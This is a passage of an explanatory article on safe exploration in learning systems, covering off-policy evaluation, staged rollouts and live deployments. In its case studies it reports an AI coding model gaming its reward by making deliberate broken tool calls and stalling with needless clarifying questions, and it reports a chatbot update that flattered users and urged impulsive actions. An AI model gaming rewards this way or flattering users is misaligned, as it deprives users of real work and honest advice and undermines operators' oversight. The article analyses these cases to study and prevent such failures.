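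They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\mu(s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ causes no catastrophe in situation $s$, and $m(s)$ is the mentor's advice there, then

$$\big|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

for some number $L$. In other words, using the advice for situation $s'$ in situation $s$ adds little risk if the two are close. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where one of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity.

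The algorithm in their 2025 paper takes these steps in each round:

1. A learning rule trained on the mentor's past advice proposes an action.
2. The system looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that same action.
3. If even that situation is too different, the system asks the mentor and follows the advice.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It sometimes asks anyway, at random, to improve the learning rule.

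In the exercise app, the mentor could be a physiotherapist. If the learning rule proposes a hard session for a user who recently had a knee operation, and the physiotherapist has recommended hard sessions only to people with healthy knees, the app checks with the physiotherapist before offering the session.

The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that the same approach also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would, even with irreversible actions, no resets and an unlimited number of possible states. Two results from 2019, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, assume a finite number of states, so a system that runs long enough could ask about every one.

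How much help the system needs depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With $n$ numbers and $T$ rounds, the bound on requests for help grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table gives this bound for a million rounds, leaving out constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of rounds in which the system may ask |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

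These are worst-case figures, and real situations may be more repetitive. But they suggest that the promise of growing independence has little practical value for a system that deals with complicated people. The safety bound improves just as slowly. With 10 numbers, halving the bound's main factor takes about four million times as many rounds.

Each way of dealing with irreversible harm adds knowledge that the system couldn't safely get from its own trials.

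| Approach | What it adds | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Enough knowledge of the surroundings to judge whether a return is possible | A way back, probably |
| Wendl and colleagues | A safe prior policy, known limits on how the world behaves, and resets | Expected cost within the limit in every episode |
| Kosoy | A finite number of states and hypotheses, and a mentor who acts only safely and sometimes chooses the best action | Reward that approaches the best possible |
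| Cohen and colleagues | A trustworthy mentor, and initial hypotheses that include the truth | Performance at least equal to the mentor's in the long run |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor with a learnable rule, and a reliable measure of similarity | Safety and reward close to the mentor's, with fewer requests over time |

The mentor's ability limits what such a system can discover. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the system never observes how well its actions turn out and learns only from the mentor's advice. If the physiotherapist always prescribes rest for back pain, the app will learn to do the same, even if most of its users would recover faster by walking.

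## How much can be learned from past records before users are exposed?

A system doesn't need a mentor's advice about an action if its records already show how that action turned out. An operator can use logged data, the records of past situations, actions and outcomes, to estimate how well a new policy would perform before any user encounters it. Researchers call this off-policy estimation, because the data come from a different policy from the one being evaluated.

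Estimates from past records can rule out many bad policies without exposing anyone to them. But they work only for outcomes the operator records and for actions the existing system sometimes takes. Operators therefore still have to try new policies on people, and technology companies usually do this in stages.

### Reweighting the records

Suppose a health app sends each user one reminder, in the morning with probability 0.75 or in the evening with probability 0.25, and records whether the user goes for a walk. The operator wants to know what would happen if the two times were equally likely.

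| User | Reminder | Current probability | New probability | Weight | Walked | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Morning | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Morning | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Evening | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The weight is the new probability divided by the current one. The evening record counts double because the new policy would send evening reminders twice as often. The weighted outcomes average 0.67, so the new policy looks better than the current one, under which half the users walked. This method is inverse propensity weighting:

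$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i,$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the new policy's probability of the recorded action $a_i$ in situation $x_i$, $p_i$ is the probability with which the system took it, and $r_i$ is the outcome. The estimate is right on average if the system logs its probabilities correctly and sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take.

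A single estimate can still be far off. If user 4 hadn't walked, the result would have been 0.17. The problem is worse for policies that make a series of choices, because the weight is then the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that record gets a weight of over a million.

### A lower bound the operator can act on

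To avoid harm, an operator needs to know how bad the new policy could plausibly be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower confidence bound on the policy's average outcome. Standard bounds work badly here because they allow for the largest possible weighted outcome. In a simulated driving task, the largest of 100,000 weighted outcomes was about 316, but the theoretical maximum was about 2.5 billion. One standard bound put the policy's average at no less than −5,831,000, although the true average could not be below 0.

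Their solution is to cap the weighted outcomes at some value $c$. Since outcomes are never negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the new policy's average is at least

$$\bar{Y} - \sqrt{\frac{2 V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7 c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ and $V$ are the average and variance of the capped outcomes. The method uses a twentieth of the records to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound. In the driving task, this gave a lower bound of 0.154, close to the estimated average of 0.191.

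For the reminder app, no weighted outcome can exceed 2, so $c$ can be 2. At 95 per cent confidence, the four records give a useless lower bound of about −6.4. With 400 records in the same proportions, the bound is 0.51, just above the current system's 0.5.

Real improvements are often smaller and need far more data. Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, where the system chose between two kinds of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With two million visitors' records, the lower bound for the new policy reached 0.077, just above the existing policy's average. With five million, it reached 0.0803.

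Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use the bound to decide whether to deploy a new policy. Their algorithm searches a fifth of the records for a promising policy, then uses the rest to compute a lower bound on that policy's performance. If the bound is at least as high as the current system's performance, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current system stays in place.

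The split matters because every extra test is another chance to approve a bad policy by luck. Testing two policies on the same records, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, can raise the overall chance to 10 per cent. The risk also accumulates over repeated deployments. The original paper put the chance of releasing at least one bad policy at no more than $2\delta$ regardless of the number of deployments, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ deployments. If an operator releases a policy every month with $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the chance of releasing at least one bad policy in a year could therefore be as high as 60 per cent. Errors were much rarer in the original paper's simulations, below 0.6 per cent in one task and absent in the other two.

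The guarantee also requires the future to resemble the past. If users' tastes or health change after the operator has collected the records, the stated confidence is only approximate.

### Letting a new search ranking take over

The Safe Exploration Algorithm, or SEA, applies the same idea continuously. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, designed it for tasks such as ranking search results, where a poor ranking frustrates users. For each query, it takes these steps:

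1. The deployed ranker, at first the company's production system, shows a list of documents. SEA records the list, its probability and the user's clicks.
2. SEA uses the weighted record to improve a new ranker that no user has seen.
3. It calculates a lower bound on the new ranker's performance and an upper bound on the deployed one's.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the new ranker takes over. Otherwise nothing changes for users.

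After a new ranker takes over, users see rankings that the old system rarely or never produced, and their clicks give SEA information that the old records could not. SEA can therefore explore, but only with a ranker that already looks better than the one it replaces.

Jagerman and colleagues proved that, at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse ranker with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, which is 90 per cent for the $\delta$ they used. SEA repeats its check after every query, so the chance of an error at some point in a long run could be much higher than $2\delta$. They saw no such error in their experiments.

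The ranking experiments used three sets of search queries and simulated users. In the hardest version, users clicked on 40 per cent of the irrelevant documents they looked at and only 60 per cent of the most relevant ones. The table gives the quality of the learned rankings after ten million queries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | SEA | Ordinary online learner |
|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | 0.32 | 0.40 |
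| Yahoo Webscope | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Istella-s | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SEA did not replace the production ranker in any of these three cases. This protected users on Istella-s, where the ordinary learner made the results worse, but it prevented an improvement in the other two. When the clicks were more informative, SEA's final rankings were about as good as the ordinary learner's.

A simpler version compared the two estimated averages without confidence bounds, which is closer to what many companies already do. It never fell below the production system either, and it often learned faster. The experiments therefore support checking a policy against past records, but they don't show that the strict bounds prevented any harm.

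### Actions that leave no record

Reweighting past records cannot estimate the outcomes of an action that the current system never takes. Those outcomes are missing from the sum, so the formula in effect counts them as zero. Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound is still valid in this case, but only because zero is the worst outcome on their scale.

The choice of scale can therefore determine whether the check protects users. Suppose the exercise app has only used its gentle plan, which scores 0.5. A new policy would give a tenth of users an untried plan that injures all of them, and each injury scores −5. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but the true average is −0.05. On the 0-to-1 scale, an injury counts as 0 and the gentle plan as 0.917. The estimate is then 0.825, which matches the true average, and the rule correctly rejects the new policy.

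On this scale, an untried plan gets the same estimate as one that injures everyone. The estimate would be the same even if the untried plan were excellent, so the rule would still reject it.

Actions that the system takes very rarely cause a milder version of the problem, because their few records get enormous weights. Bandit algorithms produce such records by design, since they explore less as they learn. This exposes fewer users to trials but makes the records less useful for learning later policies. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) estimates the size of this effect. With steady exploration, halving the worst-case shortfall of a policy learned from the records takes about four times as many records. If exploration falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, it takes about 16 times as many.

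An operator could predict the outcome of an untried action from its features, such as a new film's genre and release year. The prediction may be badly wrong, and the operator can't detect the error from the records.

### New films in a simulated recommender

Recommenders face this problem whenever they add items to their catalogues. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studied it with a simulation based on MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings. A neural network trained on the ratings determined how likely each simulated user was to enjoy each film. The current system could recommend 800 known films, and a new policy could also recommend 200 new ones. Each new policy learned from 500,000 records of the current system, and its average reward had to stay above 95 per cent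 of that system's.

The experiment compared two existing learning methods that predict how much users will like each film. One uses the predictions unchanged, and the other lowers them for films that the records cover poorly. Both also reward variety to encourage exploration. The table shows how many runs out of 30 broke the safety limit. The quality of the current system is its average reward as a share of the best possible. Choosing known films at random gives a quality of 82 per cent.

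| Quality of current system | Plain predictions | Lowered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 1 |
| 69% | 0 | 17 |
| 76% | 0 | 19 |
| 82% | 2 | 6 |
| 87% | 21 | 0 |
| 91% | 30 | 1 |
| 94% | 30 | 3 |

Plain predictions failed when the current system was good, because they were as high for the new films as for the known ones that the system had selected well. Lowered predictions failed mostly when the current system was poor, because they gave too much weight to the mediocre films it had been showing. An operator who doesn't know how close the current system is to the best possible can't tell which method to avoid.

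Checking the finished policies against 50,000 further records did not solve the problem. Kiyohara and colleagues tried three standard estimates and approved a policy if its estimate exceeded the current system's average. The ranges below cover the two learning methods.

| Estimate used for the check | Worse policies approved | Better policies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted records | 10–32% | 42–78% |
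| Predicted rewards | 100% | 0–4% |
| Both combined | 47–72% | 19–21% |

Safe OPG builds the safety check into training. It divides the records in half and uses one half to improve the policy. After each small improvement, it computes the lower bound of Thomas and colleagues from the other half. Training then puts more weight on imitating the current system's successful choices if the bound is below the safety limit, and less weight if it is above.

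Safe OPG stayed within the limit in all 210 runs, but new films made up at least a tenth of its recommendations in only 30 of them, 28 of which involved the same version of the current system. New films are rarely recommended because the lower bound counts recommendations with no past records as worth zero. A policy that gives a tenth of its recommendations to new films and otherwise copies the current system therefore has an estimated value of 90 per cent of that system's, below the limit of 95 per cent, however good the new films are. Safe OPG can recommend that many new films only if it makes up the difference by choosing better among the known ones.

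Safe OPG's guarantee is also less strict than it looks, because the method uses the second half of its records, which is meant for independent testing, thousands of times during training. The final policy therefore partly depends on those records. Thomas and colleagues instead save their test records for a single check.

### Using earlier gains to try more new films

Kiyohara and colleagues' second method, DEPSUE, releases several policies in turn and relaxes the limit if earlier ones did well. It is a version of the exploration budget in conservative bandits, applied to whole policies instead of single actions. If $C$ is the safety limit, the $k$-th policy must satisfy

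$$\hat{V}_{-}(\pi_k) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \hat{V}(\pi_j) > kC,$$

where $\hat{V}_{-}(\pi_k)$ is the lower bound for the new policy and $\hat{V}(\pi_j)$ is the average reward that an earlier policy actually earned.

Suppose the current system's average is 1 and the limit is 0.95. If the first policy earns 1.05, the second needs a lower bound of only 2 × 0.95 − 1.05 = 0.85. The second policy can then give a tenth of its recommendations to new films, even though their estimated value is zero. Users' responses to these films enter the records, so the next estimate can use them instead of a worst-case value.

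The next table compares Safe OPG, which releases one policy, with DEPSUE using five.

| Quality of current system | Safe OPG: runs with at least a tenth new films | DEPSUE: runs with at least a tenth new films | DEPSUE: runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 69% | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 76% | 28 | 27 | 0 |
| 82% | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| 87% | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 91% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 94% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

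DEPSUE explored much more in most cases, and its breaches of the limit were small. Its worst result was 93.6 per cent of the current system's average, compared with 68.4 per cent for plain predictions and 81.9 per cent for lowered ones. With only two releases, it never broke the limit. When the current system was already very good, DEPSUE had little margin to use and still showed few new films.

A second experiment, on choosing labels for Wikipedia documents, included a much simpler rule, which follows the current system 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a new label at random. This rule can't lower the expected reward by more than 5 per cent, so it meets the limit without any records. With the best of the three current systems, 5 per cent of the simple rule's choices were new labels, compared with 2.4 per cent of DEPSUE's. DEPSUE also broke the limit there in two runs out of 30.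 With the two weaker systems, DEPSUE chose more new labels than the simple rule and earned a higher reward. The methods that relied on predicted rewards broke the limit in every run.

Like other limits on total losses, this one can let one group's gains offset another's losses. In the example above, people who use the second policy may get recommendations 15 per cent worse than before.

### Releasing a change in stages

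Companies also limit the harm from a new version by giving it to a few users first. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn does this. A change goes to 1, 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of users, although it can skip stages. Before each increase, an algorithm estimates the risk for every important metric as

$$R = |\Delta| \times r \times q,$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative change in the metric among affected users, $r$ the share of users affected and $q$ the share who would receive the new version. Suppose a redesign reduces messages by 4 per cent among the half of users it affects, and the owners of that metric tolerate an overall drop of 0.5 per cent. The redesign can go to 25 per cent of users, where the risk is exactly 0.5 per cent, but not to 50. The formula sets a minimum for $r$ and $q$, so that a very harmful change still counts as risky when it reaches few people.

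SEA keeps the old system until the evidence favours the new one, whereas LinkedIn's algorithm recommends expanding the release if the evidence is still unclear after seven days. LinkedIn's algorithm also allows up to a 20 per cent chance of expanding a change whose risk is too high, but only a 1 per cent chance of holding back an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that LinkedIn has other ways to identify bad experiments quickly.

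When the rule was replayed on 484 past experiments, it stopped 29 per cent of them before the 50 per cent stage. The rest reached that stage in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The replay shows that the rule is fast, but not how many harmful changes it would have let through.

Spotify puts more of the burden of proof on the team proposing a change. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) analyses 1,296 experiments on the company's platform. The median experiment had four guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse by more than a set margin. When a team already intends to release a change, the platform checks only the guardrails, and the change goes ahead if it passes every one.

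Spotify also monitors some important metrics automatically and blocks a release only if one of them is significantly worse. Suppose the margin is 1 per cent and the measured change is −0.2 per cent, with a plausible range from −1.5 to 1.1. The change fails a guardrail test because a drop of more than 1 per cent is still plausible, but it passes the automatic check because the measured drop could be due to chance. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, acknowledge that passing this check is not evidence that a change is harmless. They defend the check as a practical compromise because teams don't have to set a margin and the company still detects major declines.

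### What a small, short test can miss

A test too small to detect a harm can do more damage than a larger, shorter one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1 per cent. LinkedIn could not detect this by testing on 10 per cent of users for two weeks, but could by testing on 50 per cent for two days, and would lose less in total. The same reasoning applies to mild harms to users, but exposing half of them at once would be reckless if the harm might be severe.

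Rare harms are especially hard to detect. Suppose a change to a health app doubles the rate of a serious injury from one user in 10,000 to two. If 20,000 users tried the new version, about four would be injured instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A standard comparison with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase needs about 235,000 users in each group, and the app has to record injuries. The new version would cause about 24 extra injuries during that test.

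The effects a test measures can depend on its timing. Heavy users are over-represented in a one-day test, and people's reactions to a new design often fade as they get used to it. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend at least a week at the 50 per cent stage. A test of that length could easily miss a harm that builds up over months, such as worsening sleep from late-night use. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5 per cent of users on the old version for more than a month to measure lasting effects, but everyone else already has the new version by then.

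More users and more time don't reveal a harm that no metric reflects. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions may get high ratings from that person and hold their attention for longer conversations. Tests can look favourable before a harmful release, as they did for OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. To catch such a harm, the operator has to anticipate it and find a way to measure it, for example by having clinicians review a sample of conversations before the release expands.

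## What has happened when systems explored on real people?

Researchers have tested most methods for safe exploration in simulations or on past records. There is less evidence from live systems, and most of it comes from the organisations that run them. In two well-documented commercial cases, a coding assistant and a chatbot, training increased the reward signal but made the product worse, because the signal left out something that mattered to users. A dental health trial reported no failure of this kind, but its algorithm could only decide whether to send a reminder. Live systems can also affect people who don't use them, as when an AI model sent a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder.

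### A coding assistant retrained every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and it trains its own coding model, Composer, partly on the responses of the people who use it. The company can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the company's training loop in March 2026:

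1. Users work with the current version of Composer. Cursor's software records their responses and converts billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into reward signals.
2. Training adjusts the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
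4. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users.

The loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, and each release tests a new policy on users. The short loop also means that nearly all the data come from the version being trained, so Cursor largely avoids the difficulty of learning about one policy from data collected under another. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

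Cursor also ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The assistant's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the number of users or the margin of error. If users had been keeping 60 of every 100 edits and the change is relative, they would now keep about 61.4. That gain is modest, but it could add up over very many edits. The first two measures, like the training reward, are based on how users respond. The tests therefore suggest that training improved roughly what it aimed to improve, but not that the code was better in ways users couldn't see.

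### Two flaws in Composer's reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that increases the reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Live training creates many opportunities for it, because a model can exploit a mistake anywhere in how a company collects responses and turns them into rewards. Cursor found two such mistakes.

The first involved the tools that Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, probably to remove faulty data. As a result, a broken call could never earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

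A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a completed task earns 1, a failed task earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected reward for trying is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$.

| Chance of success | Expected reward for trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

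Under the original rule, a broken call scores better than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half. In the last row, avoiding a bad score means the user loses a 30% chance of a finished task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, so a real attempt is now the better choice in every row.

The second mistake was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a lower score for a bad edit by not editing. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. Without that change, the share of responses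 containing edits would have fallen steeply.

In a single conversation, this exploit would be hard to distinguish from good judgement. Plaut and colleagues' safety method also has the system ask for help in unfamiliar situations, and a programmer might welcome a question before a risky change. The problem becomes visible only across many conversations, as the model asks more questions and does less work, so an operator who relied on reviewing individual replies could easily miss it.

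### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users "are less forgiving". Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it makes the model better by definition. Each attempt at cheating is then in effect a bug report that helps Cursor improve the system.

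This argument is fairly convincing for failures that users can see. A programmer who asked for a change and got a failed command or another question knows that the work isn't done. But Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching the unnecessary questions, and it doesn't say how it found the broken calls. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. Both exploits arose because it did not, so the assumption failed in the cases the argument needed to explain.

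The argument is much weaker for harms that users don't notice. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may stay hidden for months. Suppose a short version of a login page lets an attacker guess passwords without limit, and a longer version blocks repeated guesses. Users keep the short version 90 per cent of the time and the long one 88 per cent, because the long one takes more effort to review. Training on kept edits would then favour the unsafe version without any user having complained.

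In this example, most of the harm falls on people who log in to the finished website. They may never have heard of Cursor, and the reward doesn't include their losses. If someone found the flaw after a week, Cursor could have released more than 30 further versions by then. A fast loop also lets the company correct a mistake quickly, but only once someone has found it.

Jackson and colleagues don't report a case like this, and the company could catch some security flaws by testing for them before release. They expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with bugs that appear when the user runs the program, but it would help less with flaws that only an attacker will find.

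### A chatbot update that users liked

Users' approval was misleading in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning too flattering or agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting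 sycophancy.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight the thumbs signal gets:

| Weight of thumbs signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Frank |
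| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The preference switches when the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each moved 20 per cent of the weight to that signal would look harmless in separate tests but together cause the switch. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment.

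More careful exploration would not have solved this problem. If the main signal truly measures what is good for the user, each flattering reply leaves the user 0.2 worse off. But the same reply is the best available under the combined reward, which gives thumbs a 40 per cent weight. Its regret there is zero, so an algorithm that needed fewer trials would learn to flatter sooner.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

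Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, asks experienced staff to talk to it, tests for safety problems, and then runs an A/B test on a small number of users. The A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company chose to go with the positive results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

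The A/B test was a poor check because a thumbs-up counted as a good sign in both training and the test. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the test.

The statistical guarantees in the research literature would not have helped either, if an operator had applied them to the same ratings. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 70 per cent of the old model's rated answers and 74 per cent of the new model's. With enough ratings, the new model would pass the lower-confidence-bound test of Thomas and colleagues. A conservative bandit algorithm would count the new model's flattering answers as gains, and those gains would allow the system to run riskier trials.

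Monitoring after release and the ability to restore the previous version both worked. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

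Users were therefore exposed for up to five days, long enough to act on bad advice, and restoring the old model could not undo decisions they had already made. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a change that harms one user in 100,000 harms 5,000 people. OpenAI has neither estimated how many people the update harmed nor published the A/B figures.

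### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most relevant change was to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. It committed to doing this based on indirect measurements or human judgement if nothing better is available. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process. The first change matters more for problems that nobody has thought to test for, because a tester's unease can count without a metric to support it. But this change depends on managers being willing to delay a product that users seem to like.

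In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people later regret following flattering advice, but it may not when someone becomes attached to a false belief and remains grateful to the chatbot for supporting it.

OpenAI also planned an optional early test phase for some updates, so that interested users could give direct feedback before the main release. These volunteers would at least know they were trying something new, but they may not resemble the people most at risk, since someone in a crisis is probably less likely to sign up to test software.

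One of the company's biggest lessons was that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. This is a case of situation risk. Flattery in an answer about a holiday itinerary does little harm, but the same tone may be dangerous for someone thinking of stopping their medication. A thumbs-up looks the same in both conversations, so a reward that only adds up ratings won't reflect the difference in risk unless the operator also accounts for what the conversation is about.

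### A dental trial with limits set in advance

Health researchers have also let algorithms learn from people during trials of prompts for physical activity, weight loss, pain management and quitting smoking, among others. A well-documented example is Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024.

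Each participant got an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before their usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the planned messages included feedback on earlier brushing, educational information, and chances to win a gift for oneself or a charity. The algorithm could not give medical advice or change anyone's treatment, so the worst it could do directly was send too many or too few prompts.

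The designers could not use their earlier data to learn the effect of prompts, because none of the 32 people it covered over 28 days had received any. They used the data to study how people normally brush their teeth, and asked experts in oral and behavioural health for advice. They then ran a pilot with ten participants before the main trial.

The algorithm was a version of Thompson sampling. In each situation, it estimated the advantage of a prompt, which is the expected reward with a prompt minus the expected reward without one. It then sent the prompt with probability

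$$\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\text{advantage})\big],$$

where the average covers all the values of the advantage that are plausible given the data, each weighted by its probability. In standard Thompson sampling, $\rho$ is 1 if the advantage is positive and 0 otherwise, so $\pi$ is the probability that a prompt is better. Oralytics used a smooth S-shaped curve for $\rho$ instead. With a smooth curve, a tiny change in the estimates can't turn "almost never" into "almost always", which makes the results of the trial easier to reproduce.

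The reward combined the quality of the person's brushing with an estimate of how much a prompt now would weaken later prompts. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing tonight but irritates the participant, so that each of the next three prompts adds 4 seconds less than it would have. The total effect is a loss of 2 seconds, but a reward based only on tonight's brushing would count the prompt as a success.

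The team also kept the algorithm's choices random so that researchers could later compare what happened with and without a prompt. This meant participants sometimes got the less promising action. Random choices were easier to justify in Oralytics because neither action could do much harm.

### How the trial handled failures

The trial was publicly registered, and the ethics board of the University of California, Los Angeles, approved its protocol and consent procedures. The participants had therefore agreed to join a study, whereas most people who use a commercial product don't know which version they are testing. Registration also limited what the researchers could change during the trial. Major changes to the algorithm would have made the results hard to interpret, so the team had to plan its responses to problems beforehand. Cursor, by contrast, could rewrite its reward function whenever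 it found a flaw.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the monitoring system. The team worried that too many prompts might burden people, teach them to ignore the app or lead them to drop out, while too few would deprive them of the benefit. They set upper and lower limits on the number of prompts. Staff checked every day how many each participant had received, and contacted the engineers if the number was outside the limits. The check applied to each person separately, so one participant's good results could not offset another's excessive prompts, which a limit on total losses would allow.

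The app also had three fallbacks for technical failures. Every morning, the system produced a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days and sent it to the participant's phone. If a new schedule didn't arrive, the phone followed the last one it had received. If the system couldn't work out a personalised schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of one half. If data were missing or malformed, the system stored the record but didn't learn from it.

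Trella and colleagues published a log of the failures in the main trial, and all three fallbacks came into use:

| Failure | Days on which it happened | Participants affected per day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Follow the last schedule |
| The system couldn't read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | Send prompts at random |
| Data from the app were missing | 8 | 1 | Leave the record out of learning |

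None of these failures involved exploration, but each could have affected what participants received or what the algorithm learned. The simplest fallback, following the previous day's plan, covered the most people. Despite the safeguards, the system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, and the researchers could not use that data.

Random prompts are an acceptable fallback only because sending a prompt and not sending one are both fairly safe. A system that chose drug doses could not safely choose them at random when its database failed. Trella and colleagues note in their paper on monitoring that when an action may have side effects, the patient's current condition should restrict which actions are available.

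### What the dental algorithm learned

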